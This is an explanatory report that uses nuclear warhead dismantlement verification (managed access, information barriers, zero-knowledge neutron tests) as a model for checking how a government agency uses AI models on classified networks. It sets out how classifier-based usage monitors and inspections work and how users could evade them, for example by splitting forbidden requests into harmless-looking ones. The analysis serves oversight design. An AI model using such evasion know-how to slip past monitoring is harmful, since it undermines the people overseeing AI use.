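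The inspectors arrived with a draft health and safety plan and an outline for their report. They expected a full briefing, building plans and access to every relevant area, and they wanted to confirm the site's location by GPS. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, the hosts refused on the first day to release maps or allow GPS readings, and would say nothing about transport vehicles or timetables. The inspectors asked to count all ten bombs and to know how the containers were built. The hosts withheld the construction details because the container was part of the physical security around the bomb. The inspectors knew from the declaration only that the weapon was a plutonium bomb, and the hosts would say nothing more about its design.

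For the second day, the hosts offered two visits to the storage building, each for four inspectors and at most 75 minutes. They cited explosives and radiation rules, which were genuine, but they also wanted small, short visits because such visits are easier to control.

The 75 minutes gave the inspectors less time in the room with the container than they had expected. They thought "the facility" meant only that room, but the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. Changing took up much of the time. In the room, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, away from the walls and the container, though one could approach the container to check the seals. The limit on numbers also split the team between buildings, which made it harder to coordinate.

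The inspectors completed their tasks but had low confidence in the results. They left with a general idea of the building but no clear understanding of how it fitted into the rest of the dismantlement process. Because they could not explore the inside or see the adjoining areas, they could not identify routes a host might use to divert material. Without details of the container and the room, they also could not judge how a host might fool a radiation detector there.

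Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a cooperative host makes inspection easier and raises confidence. Comparing the 2009 and 2010 inspections supports this, but some of the difference in confidence must come from how long the inspectors had and how well they knew the site. The 2009 team had already visited once and then spent several days following a dismantlement, while the 2010 team had one day at an unfamiliar building.

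*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) states that only agreed, unambiguous procedures can protect an inspection against a change in either side's behaviour. The two governments expected improvised visits to be of little value, because a cautious host will restrict anything it has not planned for. They also advised hosts to ask why a given fact is classified. For example, a site might share some details of its physical security and add other protection to compensate, but it could never do the same with a warhead design.

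### How close allies lost confidence

The United States and the United Kingdom have run similar exercises, which were legally easier because a 1958 agreement allows the two countries to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. A failed precaution would therefore not count as a leak. Even so, their sites handled visitors very differently.

At Burghfield in 2002, selected staff answered the American visitors' questions in their own words. Some of the questions were searching, but according to the National Nuclear Security Administration the staff gave nothing sensitive away. At Pantex, the US warhead plant, in 2006, staff gave answers that the site had scripted and reviewed beforehand. The visitors at first wondered whether these people really worked there, but became more confident as they received more information. The script protected secrets, but it also kept the visitors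 from seeing how a person responds to an unexpected question, which they had relied on as evidence. The organisers concluded that they could not have given the same degree of access at Pantex on an unclassified visit.

The largest joint exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. The United Kingdom played Avalonia and the United States played Tachonia, two more invented countries (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). After 18 months of preparation and negotiation, American inspectors monitored the dismantlement of an Avalonian mock warhead that contained real fissile material.

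The trouble arose over checking the inspection equipment. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the review's account. The inspectors did not expect to explain why they wanted a test or rejected a device. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled test could lead to a false finding that they had broken the treaty. The hosts' questions "felt intrusive and controlling" to the inspectors. When the inspectors deflected the questions, the hosts began to doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

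This happened even though neither side had caught the other cheating. They were allies who had worked together for a decade, but they had never agreed on when either had to explain its decisions to the other. An AI contract could settle this in a sentence or two by stating which of the verifier's choices and which of the agency's refusals require a written reason.

### Confidence and trust

After three exercises, the UK–Norway planners were unsure what their inspectors had meant by "high confidence". To find out, they worked with King's College London from 2013 to run a series of exercises for students. The King's researchers treated confidence as what a person knows to be true from evidence, and trust as what a person believes to be true because of positive expectations about someone else's motives and intentions.

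The UK-Norway Initiative explained that a state may trust another completely and have almost no ability to detect a change in its behaviour, or may distrust it and still be confident of noticing a violation. Verification has to produce confidence whatever the level of trust. The Initiative warned that inspectors who have become familiar with their hosts may mistake trust in the people for confidence in the process. The inspectors of June 2009 may have done this when they counted good cooperation as a reason for confidence.

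*Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) draws on six of these simulations, with participants from the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. The full results appeared in the book *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues, 2018). Brunts (2020), reviewing the book, describes the central scenario. Inspectors visit a dismantlement site where there is a gap in the chain of custody, the record of where an item has been. The hosts offer an explanation, and the two sides negotiate over whether it is acceptable, although nobody can go back and observe what happened.

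The researchers found that trust played a "subtle but powerful role" in how participants judged such gaps. They called it "reductive, and even dangerous" to think of verification as purely technical. The finding is plausible, but it rests on qualitative data from a small number of simulations. The researchers asked for further study of cases in which the parties are adversaries or one of them may be lying. Brunts expects trust to matter far more in those cases, though this is a guess.

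Some treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, already provide for managed access, but none has applied it to dismantling warheads. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a 2026 project of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, notes that no treaty has yet included warhead verification. The evidence on how managed access would work for warheads therefore comes from people who knew they were taking part in an exercise and mostly wanted it to work.

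### Cleared provider staff as inspectors

A provider could apply the same approach to a classified network by sending its own employees to read a sample of the records. The employees would hold security clearances, so the agency could show them far more than Torland showed Luvania. The agency would still want to limit what they see and take away, and most of the controls from the exercises have an equivalent there.

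| Control in the exercises | Equivalent for AI records | Cost to the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | A clearance for each inspector | The government decides who inspects and when they can start |
| Escort | An agency official who sits in and can stop a search | Work proceeds only when the official is free |
| Shrouding | Fixed labels, such as "person 12", in place of names | They cannot tell whether person 12 is an American |
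| Host-supplied equipment | An agency computer, on which agency staff run the searches | They must find a way to trust the computer |
| Numbered notepads | Notes that stay in the room until the agency has read them | Delay, and disputes over deletions |
| Inspector Station | An unclassified office nearby | They cannot discuss the records there |

The work would begin with getting security clearances for the inspectors. The US government took 18 months to vet Anthropic as a company, so a provider that waits until the model is in use to start this process could have no inspectors for the first year. The provider should propose more names than it needs, and the contract should set a deadline for the agency to accept or reject each one. The inspectors should not be the engineers who help the agency use the model every day, because an engineer who has spent a year solving the agency's problems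 would find it difficult to keep a professional distance. Norway and the United Kingdom advised inspectors to keep that distance, and in the 2009 exercise relations grew friendlier as the week went on.

The parties then have to **agree what the inspectors may read**. The least sensitive material is information about requests, such as the time, the account, the model version and the score from any safety classifier. The text of requests that a classifier flagged is more sensitive. The inspectors would also need some unflagged requests, along with what the same user asked before and after. The most sensitive material is documents outside the AI system, such as the order that authorised a search. The parties should also agree whether the inspectors can question the analysts, and whether the analysts may answer freely, as at Burghfield, or only from a script.

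The inspectors would read the sample in a closed room on the agency's premises. The agency would first lock the log for the period so that it could no longer change the entries. The inspectors would then choose records using random numbers they generated themselves. If they chose before the log was locked, the agency could alter the records they had picked. Agency staff would retrieve the records while the inspectors watched. This procedure assumes that the log contains every request, which the inspectors cannot establish by reading it.

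In the earlier example, a user who wants to match phone locations to names must first declare an order and the target's status. Suppose the inspectors find an entry marked "foreign person", with an order number, and ask to see the order. If it names the phone's owner as a suspected foreign arms dealer, the entry passes. If it concerns someone else, the entry is a possible breach. If the official replies that the order belongs to a programme the inspectors may not see, they can only record the case as undecided.

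The last step is **clearing a report for release**. The inspectors write a short unclassified version, and the agency checks it for secrets. An agency that dislikes the conclusion could do the most damage at this step, so the parties should agree on the report's form before the first inspection. The report could give the period, the sample size, and the number of records that passed, failed or remained undecided, with ranges if the exact numbers are sensitive. The agency should have perhaps 30 days to remove secrets, but should not be able to change findings. If no report appears by then, the provider should be entitled to treat the inspection as incomplete and use any remedy in the contract.

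### What cleared staff cannot do

A person who accepts a security clearance must keep classified information secret from an employer as much as from a newspaper. An inspector who reads that an agency has tracked an American journalist cannot tell the company's chief executive. Doing so could end the inspector's career and might be a crime. Colleagues with clearances may hear about it only if they also have an official reason to know. Beyond what those colleagues learn, the company has only the unclassified report. Outsiders cannot tell from a public statement that "our cleared staff are involved" whether those staff found anything. The inspector could take the matter to an oversight body inside the government, but the company may never learn what happened next.

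A clearance also does not entitle its holder to see everything at that level. The agency must agree that the person needs the information for official work, a rule known as need to know. An agency could reasonably say that checking compliance with a supplier's contract is not such work, unless the contract states that it is. The most secret programmes admit only people on their own access lists, and a Top Secret clearance is not enough to get on them. Restricted uses may take place in exactly these programmes. The agency could partly remedy this by disclosing how many records it withheld from the sample, or at least their share of the total. A clean report means little if the agency withheld 40% of the records, whereas an inspection still covers most use if it withheld 2%.

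The inspectors would also depend on the host. The government grants their clearance and can withdraw it, and the agency provides the room, the computer, the log and the escort. Provider staff have some reason not to investigate thoroughly, because the agency is a customer and the company could lose its contract if they found misuse.

Relations can also deteriorate quickly. The Pentagon formally broke with Anthropic about eight months after the two signed their contract. A provider that designs its inspections for a host like the Torland of 2009 could later face one like the Torland of 2010. It should settle the details while both sides still want the contract, including how many inspectors may come, how often, for how long, and what counts as part of "the facility".

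Finally, there may be far too few people to do the work. Torland ran short of escorts with only one mock bomb to look after, whereas an agency may send its models many thousands of requests a day. If a fraction *p* of requests break a rule and the inspectors read *n* requests at random, the chance that they see at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If one request in 10,000 is a breach, a sample of 3,000 gives them only a 26% chance of seeing one, and they need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Reading that many at two minutes each would take one person 1,000 hours, or 25 full working weeks, and that person would have to recognise the breach on sight.

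Inspectors are more likely to find violations if they read every request that a classifier has flagged and a random sample of the rest. This works well against careless users, but if a user knows how to word a request so that the classifier misses it, inspectors would see it only if it fell in the random sample. To examine all the records, the parties would need software that reads them on the agency's own network and gives the inspectors only the result.

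## Getting a pass or fail answer out of secret data

Arms control specialists call such a system an information barrier. It takes in secret data, applies criteria both sides agreed on in advance, and releases only an unclassified result, such as pass or fail. The detector with the red and green lights in the 2009 exercise was an early version. An AI barrier could tell a provider whether an agency had broken a usage restriction without anyone outside the agency reading a prompt. However, it would produce far more false alarms than a radiation detector.

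### The UK–Norway instrument

The UK–Norway barrier consists of a germanium detector that picks up gamma rays from a sealed container and a battery-powered electronic unit that analyses them. Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the unit's software can check whether the energies match the material the host declared. A green result confirms the declared material. A red result, according to Norway and the United Kingdom, means that the material is absent or that there is too little of it. The unit deletes the data as soon as it has shown the result.

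Deletion protects the host, because nobody can later extract the measurements from the unit. But if the two sides disagree about a red light, they cannot go back to the data and can only measure the container again.

The two countries each built a prototype from the same design. For the 2009 exercise, the software checked for cobalt-60, which is easy to recognise because it emits two strong gamma rays of well-known energies. Plutonium is harder to recognise because it is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, while plutonium from power reactors contains much more plutonium-240.

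The exact plutonium mixture in a warhead may be secret, so the developers chose a test that does not reveal it. According to the UK-Norway Initiative, the software estimates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and reports only whether it is above an agreed threshold. If the threshold were 10, samples with ratios of 12 and 16 would both get a green light, and the inspectors could not tell them apart.

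In autumn 2012 the team tested the instrument at Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. They measured plutonium samples of hundreds of grams each, with a range of isotope ratios. They then modified the instrument to improve its accuracy, and in 2014 tested the new analysis on internationally recognised standard samples. They used the results to estimate how often the instrument would wrongly show green or red in a laboratory, but did not give the rates in their 2015 account.

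The developers considered it more important to work out what a light means when nobody outside the host state knows the item's true ratio. An item far above the threshold will almost always get the right light, but one just above it will get the wrong light much more often. An inspector who sees only the light cannot tell which kind is in the container.

The developers published their algorithm, so other researchers could look for faults. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, ran it on gamma-ray data from the project's own plutonium samples. They found discrepancies in how it fits peaks in the data and concluded that the developers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also examined how other radioactive sources could distort the result, which matters because a cheating host could hide such a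 source near the container. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the algorithm on used reactor fuel. Its results mostly agreed with those of PC-FRAM, another analysis program, but other radioactive substances in the fuel caused some differences. The agreement supports the method's arithmetic, but used fuel is too different from a warhead to show how the instrument would perform in an inspection.

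### Attributes and templates

The UK–Norway instrument tests an attribute, a property that both sides have agreed a warhead should have. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency took the same approach in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, which looked for ways to verify secret forms of material from weapons. The initiative confirmed only that plutonium was present, that its mass met a minimum, and that its isotopes were within agreed limits. MacArthur (2001) describes a system that combines a gamma-ray detector with a neutron counter and checks four attributes against unclassified thresholds: the presence of plutonium, its isotope ratio, its mass, and whether it is metallic.

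The alternative is to compare the item with a template, a reference item that the inspectors already accept as genuine. The equipment measures a kind of fingerprint for each and reports whether the two match. The fingerprint can be quite simple. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, note that the Trusted Radiation Identification System, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy band. The Sandia system is based on one that Pantex has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium warhead cores in containers.

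*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) compares attribute measurement with template matching. Once the parties have set thresholds for the attributes, the host knows exactly which substitutions will pass. If the minimum mass were 500 grams, for example, a host could take four kilograms of plutonium from a warhead, present 500 grams and keep the rest. Template matching can detect this and can also distinguish one type of warhead from another. Negotiators have nevertheless preferred attributes, in particular because inspectors can test them without a secret reference object. Template matching also has its own initialisation problem, because a match is meaningful only if the reference is genuine.

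### Comparing warheads without revealing them

Both methods normally need a barrier, because the equipment records secret data and then has to hide it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret data. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

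They illustrated it with an example in which Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number. She sets out ten pairs of buckets, picks a large random number for each pair, and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If each pair matches, he has good reason to believe the tenth does too. Alice then empties each bag into one of the two remaining buckets. If Bob counts the same total in both, the bags held the same number, but he can't work out what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

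In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the item and strikes a set of detectors behind it. Each detector contains a liquid in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so it needs no electronics. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons than light parts, so the bubble counts would together form an image of the design. To prevent this, the host preloads every detector with bubbles before the inspection. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, give the rule as

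*N*<sub>pre</sub> + *N*<sub>exp</sub> = *N*<sub>max</sub>

where *N*<sub>pre</sub> is the preload, *N*<sub>exp</sub> is the count that a genuine warhead should add at that position, and *N*<sub>max</sub> is a total that both sides know in advance.

Suppose *N*<sub>max</sub>, the count with nothing in the beam, is 1,200. If a genuine warhead should add 700 bubbles at one position and 300 at another, the host preloads 500 and 900. A matching item brings both detectors to about 1,200. The inspector sees the same total everywhere, apart from random variation of about 35 bubbles, so the result contains no image. A fake that adds 850 bubbles at the first position would produce 1,350, well outside the random variation.

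A cheating host could prepare preloads that fit the fake instead, so the inspector decides at random which set to use on which item after the host has prepared the detectors. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated the odds for one genuine reference and nine fakes. The host makes nine preloads that fit the fakes and one that fits the reference. The inspector has a one in ten chance of pairing every preload with an item it fits. If the test misses a mismatch at most 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Repeating the test with new random choices lowers that chance further.

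*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) reported calculations in which the method distinguished altered objects well and revealed nothing about genuine ones. In an earlier simulation, Glaser, Barak and Goldston replaced the tungsten rings in a test object with lead ones and set the test to fail 5% of genuine items. The best statistical test then missed fewer than 1% of the fakes when it used 60 to 65 detectors.

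Philippe and colleagues built a small version with seven detectors and cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium cover. A matching pattern gave the expected flat result. The experiment clearly detected three altered patterns, in which the team swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. The evidence was weaker when the team replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one. Random variation alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1.3% of the time, and the team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases. The experiment showed that the principle works, but it used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

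The design stays secret only if the item matches. If a host presented an empty container, all 1,200 neutron counts would reach the first position and the detector would show 1,700. The inspector could subtract 1,200, find the preload of 500, and work out that a genuine warhead adds 700. Doing this at every position would reveal the image. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent, since a host who cheats risks revealing the design.

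An honest host can also leak information by mistake, as Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia point out in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. If the warhead is slightly out of position, the edges of its parts show up as excess counts on one side and missing counts on the other. The beam must also deliver the right dose. If it delivered 10% too little in the example above, the two detectors would show 1,130 and 1,170, and the shortfalls of 70 and 30 would be a faint copy of the secret image. Small errors of this kind can add up over many inspections, even if the item passes every time. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest that the host shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector could learn that there was a difference but not where.

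*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment with a different kind of protection. The host places a filter of unknown thickness in the beam along with the warhead, so inspectors can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the two. If the filter contains one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, the upper limit this sets on the warhead's contents is too high to be useful. Neither method shows that the reference item is a real warhead. Marleau and colleagues note that all the items a host declares could match each other perfectly and still be equivalent to an empty container.

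### An information barrier for AI logs

An AI version would read logs instead of gamma rays:

1. The agency's system records every request and answer in a log that never leaves the classified network.
2. A safety classifier that both sides have agreed on reads the log there and gives each request a score.
3. A program counts the requests that score above an agreed level.
4. At an agreed time the agency releases the count, or only a yes or no that depends on whether the count is above a limit.

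Claude Gov's monitor already produces such scores on the host's side. But there is no agreed rule for turning them into an unclassified answer, and Anthropic has no right to receive one.

This design tests for an attribute. The zero-knowledge method would be hard to transfer because the host must calculate in advance how a genuine item will affect each detector, and nobody can predict a day's prompts. Matching against a reference could still help with routine work. If a program sends the model the same instruction with every new document, the parties could register that instruction, and software could confirm that each request uses it word for word. Someone would still have to establish that the registered instruction is permitted, and a user could hide a forbidden request in the document.

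An AI barrier should also delete less than the UK–Norway instrument does. Inspectors who doubt a reading can measure the warhead again, at least until the host dismantles it. But a prompt may leave no trace except the log, so the agency would have to preserve the log, locked, until the deadline for disputes had passed. It could still delete the classifier's working copies.

Publishing the method is also riskier. UK–Norway researchers could publish their algorithm because the secret was in the data, but a provider wants to keep its classifier secret from the agency whose network it runs on. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a similar conflict in audits of AI companies, where the auditor wants to keep its tests private and the company wants to protect its model. It concludes that current methods protect the auditor's secrets especially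 poorly.

In principle, a classifier could run on encrypted data using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* applies this idea to warheads. The agency could encrypt its log, the provider could run the classifier on its own machines, and the agency could decrypt only the result. The provider would keep its classifier secret, but the agency would have to let encrypted copies of its most sensitive records leave the network. The calculation is also much slower than an ordinary one, which matters with a million requests a day.

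Any barrier can check only what the log contains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A classifier helps with declared uses, but it cannot find a copy of the model that runs without a log. The provider also needs evidence that the agency is running the agreed classifier and has not altered its output.

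### Existing work on private usage analysis

AI companies already analyse conversations that their staff are not supposed to read freely. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, uses language models to summarise each conversation and groups similar summaries. It releases descriptions only of large groups. Another model scores how well a text protects privacy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic has applied Clio to more than four million conversations to find out which economic tasks people use Claude for.

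*Urania* (2025) points out that these protections are heuristic, meaning they seem sensible but come with no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, explains two ways one conversation can leak. An unusual conversation can shift the centre of a group, changing which other conversations belong to it, and it can also influence the wording of the summary. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for the same kind of leak.

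Urania adds a formal guarantee called differential privacy. A procedure has this property if adding or removing any single record changes the probability of every possible output by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. A common variant also allows a very small probability of failure. Urania adds random noise when it forms the groups, and again to counts of the keywords in each group. A language model then writes a summary from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations. In one evaluation, an attack meant to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data had little success, and evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a system without the guarantee.

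*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026) used Urania to study what people ask Nano Banana, Google's image model, to create or edit. The researchers wrote that they could not have done the study if they had needed to look at the images. This is good evidence that the method is practical for real conversations, but the study was meant to describe common uses, while a verifier looks for rare ones. Ten forbidden requests among a million would probably not form a group large enough to appear in a summary.

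Differential privacy is easier to apply to a simple count. With ε = 1, standard random noise would typically change a daily total by one or two, which hardly matters if the total is around a thousand. But the guarantee protects single records, and an agency mainly wants to hide whole operations. If an operation involves 500 requests, the limit on how much it can change the probability of any published total rises from a factor of *e* to *e*<sup>500</sup>, which is no protection at all. Hiding it would take about 500 times as much noise, which would also hide most breaches.

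Other projects have let outsiders query private data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot from the Christchurch Call, an initiative against terrorist and violent extremist content online. The non-profit OpenMined worked with the French video platform Dailymotion on software that let external researchers study, without seeing the records, which videos the platform had shown to users. OpenMined also worked with Twitter and LinkedIn.

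OpenMined then tested a case in which both sides had secrets to protect. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The evaluator wants to keep its questions secret so that a developer cannot train a model to pass, and the developer wants to keep the model secret. Both put their material into a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that is supposed to be closed even to the machine's owner. The evaluation runs there, and only the result comes out.

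The 2024 pilot showed that the two organisations could connect their systems in this way, but neither was protecting a real secret. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public set of biology questions. It produced useful feedback on security and ease of use. OpenMined has since reported an evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model in which each side kept its own material confidential. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect private data.

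For a classified network, the agency's log would replace the model and the provider's classifier would replace the questions. The pilots are evidence that two parties can get a joint result without exchanging secrets, but they did not involve a hostile host, a classified network or a continuous record of use. Checking a log would also require finding a few breaches among a million ordinary requests, which evaluating a model does not.

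### An illustrative example with ten breaches a day

Suppose an agency sends its model 1,000,000 requests a day, and 10 of them are forbidden. The classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted ones. On an average day it would flag 9 forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be real breaches. A light that turned red whenever the classifier flagged something would be red every day, even on days without a breach.

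The agency could instead release the number of flags, and the provider could check whether it exceeds the expected 1,000. But the number of false flags varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32 a day (the square root of 1,000), so the provider would not notice an extra 9 flags on one day.

Over a longer period the excess grows faster than the variation. After *n* days the breaches have added 9*n* flags, while the standard deviation of the total is about 31.6√*n*. A common standard of evidence is an excess of three standard deviations, which chance alone would produce only about once in 740 periods. The expected excess reaches this level when

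9*n* = 3 × 31.6√*n*, so *n* ≈ 111 days.

Even then, the provider would have only a 50% chance of detecting the excess, because the actual count is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. To have a 95% chance, it would have to wait about 267 days.

A better classifier would help a great deal, but that advantage quickly disappears as breaches become rarer. The catch rate is 90% throughout the table, although in practice reducing false alarms usually means missing more breaches.

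| Permitted requests wrongly flagged | False flags a day | Wait with 10 breaches a day | Wait with 1 breach a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 111 days | 30 years |
| 0.01% | 100 | 11 days | 3 years |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 day | 111 days |

All these figures assume that the parties know the false-flag rate exactly. If they believe it is 0.1% and it is actually 0.101%, an innocent agency will produce 10 extra flags a day, slightly more than the guilty agency does in the example. To measure the rate precisely enough, they would need to observe about 111,000 false flags, which would take 111 million requests that someone had already confirmed as permitted. The rate would also change whenever the agency's work changed. A classifier that looks for attempts to track Americans might raise more false flags in a month when analysts were reading about an American company.

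The calculation also treats each flag as independent, but one task can generate many similar requests. If false flags came in groups of ten, the daily standard deviation would rise from 32 to 100, and the wait would increase from 111 days to about 1,100. A count threshold is therefore useful mainly against large violations. If an agency began making 1,000 forbidden requests a day, the daily number of flags would almost double and the provider would notice at once.

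### Reviewers inside the network

The results are much better if people with security clearances examine the flags before anything leaves. Checking 1,009 flags a day at two minutes each would take about 34 hours, or the work of four or five people. If they recognise all nine breaches and wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, they would report about 19 breaches a day, of which 10 would be mistakes. The standard deviation of the mistakes would fall to about 3, so the excess would reach three standard deviations in about a day instead of 111.

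An agency would not accept a system that falsely accused it ten times a day, so the reviewers would also have to check the order behind each of the 19 requests before reporting a breach. The unclassified answer would then be the number of confirmed breaches and the number of undecided cases.

Reviewers can learn whether there is a problem by reading only some of the flags. Nearly one flag in a hundred is a breach, compared with one request in 100,000 overall. Reading about 330 randomly chosen flags takes 11 hours and gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach. For the same chance without a classifier, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 requests, which would take 10,000 hours.

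The classifier still misses one breach in ten on the test the parties used to measure it. Someone trying to avoid detection will succeed more often than that, for example by dividing a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. When reviewers sample unflagged requests, they should therefore concentrate on accounts with access to sensitive data, such as location records from a broker. They would also have to judge difficult cases consistently from month to month, or a change of reviewers could look like a change in the agency's conduct.

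### How much the answer reveals

A daily pass or fail answer releases at most one bit of information, the amount needed to distinguish two equally likely possibilities. A year of answers releases at most 365 bits, less than it takes to store a typical sentence. The answers reveal even less if they are nearly always the same. If the agency fails on one day in a hundred, they release 0.08 bits a day on average. If it always passes, they reveal only that it passed, much like the flat result from a genuine warhead.

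A daily count releases more information, about seven bits given the variation in the example, although most of it is random. But the number of bits does not measure how valuable the information is. Suppose the agency's staff send 100,000 extra requests in one day while preparing an operation, all permitted. These would produce about 100 extra false flags, an excess of three standard deviations. The provider could not tell whether the agency had broken a rule or was about to act. An adversary who obtained the counts might correctly guess which by using other news.

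Even a yes or no can reveal an operation if the operation pushes the number of flags over the limit. The agency could not solve this by withholding the answer on sensitive days, because a missing answer would also be a signal. Dividing the number of flags by the total number of requests would correct for busy days, but the agency should do the division inside the network because the total is also sensitive.

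The simplest protection is to release answers rarely and on a fixed schedule. For example, the agency could publish one answer for each quarter, a month after the quarter ends. An observer could not link a result to a particular day, but the provider would learn of a breach up to four months late. Without reviewers, the provider might never learn of it. Over 90 days, the breaches in the example would add 810 flags to a total with a standard deviation of 300, so a limit set at three standard deviations would detect them only 38% of the time. With reviewers, a quarterly answer would be reliable.

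The agency also has to control who chooses the question. A provider that could replace the classifier every day could ask whether any request mentioned a certain port, then a certain ship, and so on. Each answer would reveal only one bit, but 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from a million. The agency therefore has good reason to test every new version and to limit how often the provider can supply one. However, the provider needs to update the classifier when users learn to avoid it. One compromise is to allow an update each quarter, when the answer is released, and to run the new version on the old log as well. This would show whether the previous classifier had missed anything, but it would also reveal one more bit.

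## Trusting the checking equipment

The provider can't trust a quarterly answer if the agency can rig the machine that produces it, and the agency won't run a machine that might leak more than the answer to the provider. Arms control specialists use "authentication" for the verifier's assurance that the equipment reports accurately, and "certification" for the host's assurance that it leaks no secrets.

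Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe what the host and the inspector each need in order to trust a warhead detector. The host must be confident that the device has no hidden channel that could leak secrets, whether by design or through a malfunction. The inspector must be confident that the result comes from a real measurement and that the device has no hidden switch the host could use to change it.

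Either requirement is fairly easy to meet on its own. A host that builds the detector can be sure that it leaks nothing, but the inspectors have no reason to trust it. Alexander Glaser warned in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the detector and controls the room can make "a machine that always gives you a green light". If the inspectors build the detector, the host has to worry that it hides a recorder. Kütt and Glaser concluded that no device had satisfied both sides in almost thirty years of research.

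### The advantage of handling the device last

Whichever side handles a detector last can undo the other side's check. If the inspectors examine the detector, find nothing wrong and leave it with the host overnight, they can't be sure the next day that it is unchanged. The host has the same problem if it examines the detector first and the inspectors then carry it to the warhead.

At a secret site, the host nearly always controls the checking equipment. It will not admit equipment it has not checked, or release equipment that has measured a warhead, in case some of the data is still inside. After the 2010 exercise, the UK-Norway Initiative concluded that managed access has to cover equipment as well as people, from the time the equipment arrives until it is removed.

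Choosing equipment at random can remove much of the host's advantage. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a circuit board, and the inspectors randomly choose one for the measurement and take the other nine home to examine. If their examination always finds an alteration, the host has at most a 10% chance of cheating undetected, because altering more than one board guarantees that the inspectors take an altered one home. If the examination finds only one altered board in five, the host does best by altering four or five boards, and its chance rises to about 20%. But if the inspectors cannot detect a certain kind of alteration, the host can make it on all ten boards and succeed every time.

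The inspectors must also know that the board they chose is the one in the machine. Inspectors had a similar problem in 2009 with seals that the host supplied. They glued glitter to each seal, photographed the random pattern, and later compared photographs using their own software. The host had not made these patterns and could not easily copy them. But some of the seals peeled off painted walls, and Norway and the United Kingdom thought the method might be good enough only for short periods, because a state has the resources to exploit any weakness given time. This is a concern for servers on classified networks, which may stay in place for years.

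### Joint design in the UK–Norway Initiative

From the beginning, the UK–Norway team tried to make its instrument easy to authenticate. The two countries considered a joint design essential because the instrument's only output is a coloured light, which gives an inspector nothing else to check. They used standard commercial parts and laid out the electronic unit so that unauthorised changes would be easy to find. According to Kütt and Glaser, the processor is a simple 8-bit microcontroller, and the team published the circuit diagrams and software.

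The unit consists of interchangeable modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to swap any module and can then examine the parts thoroughly. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the data processor, which has handled the secret data. They would most want to examine the processor because it determines the colour of the light. They can examine spare copies, but not the one that produced the result.

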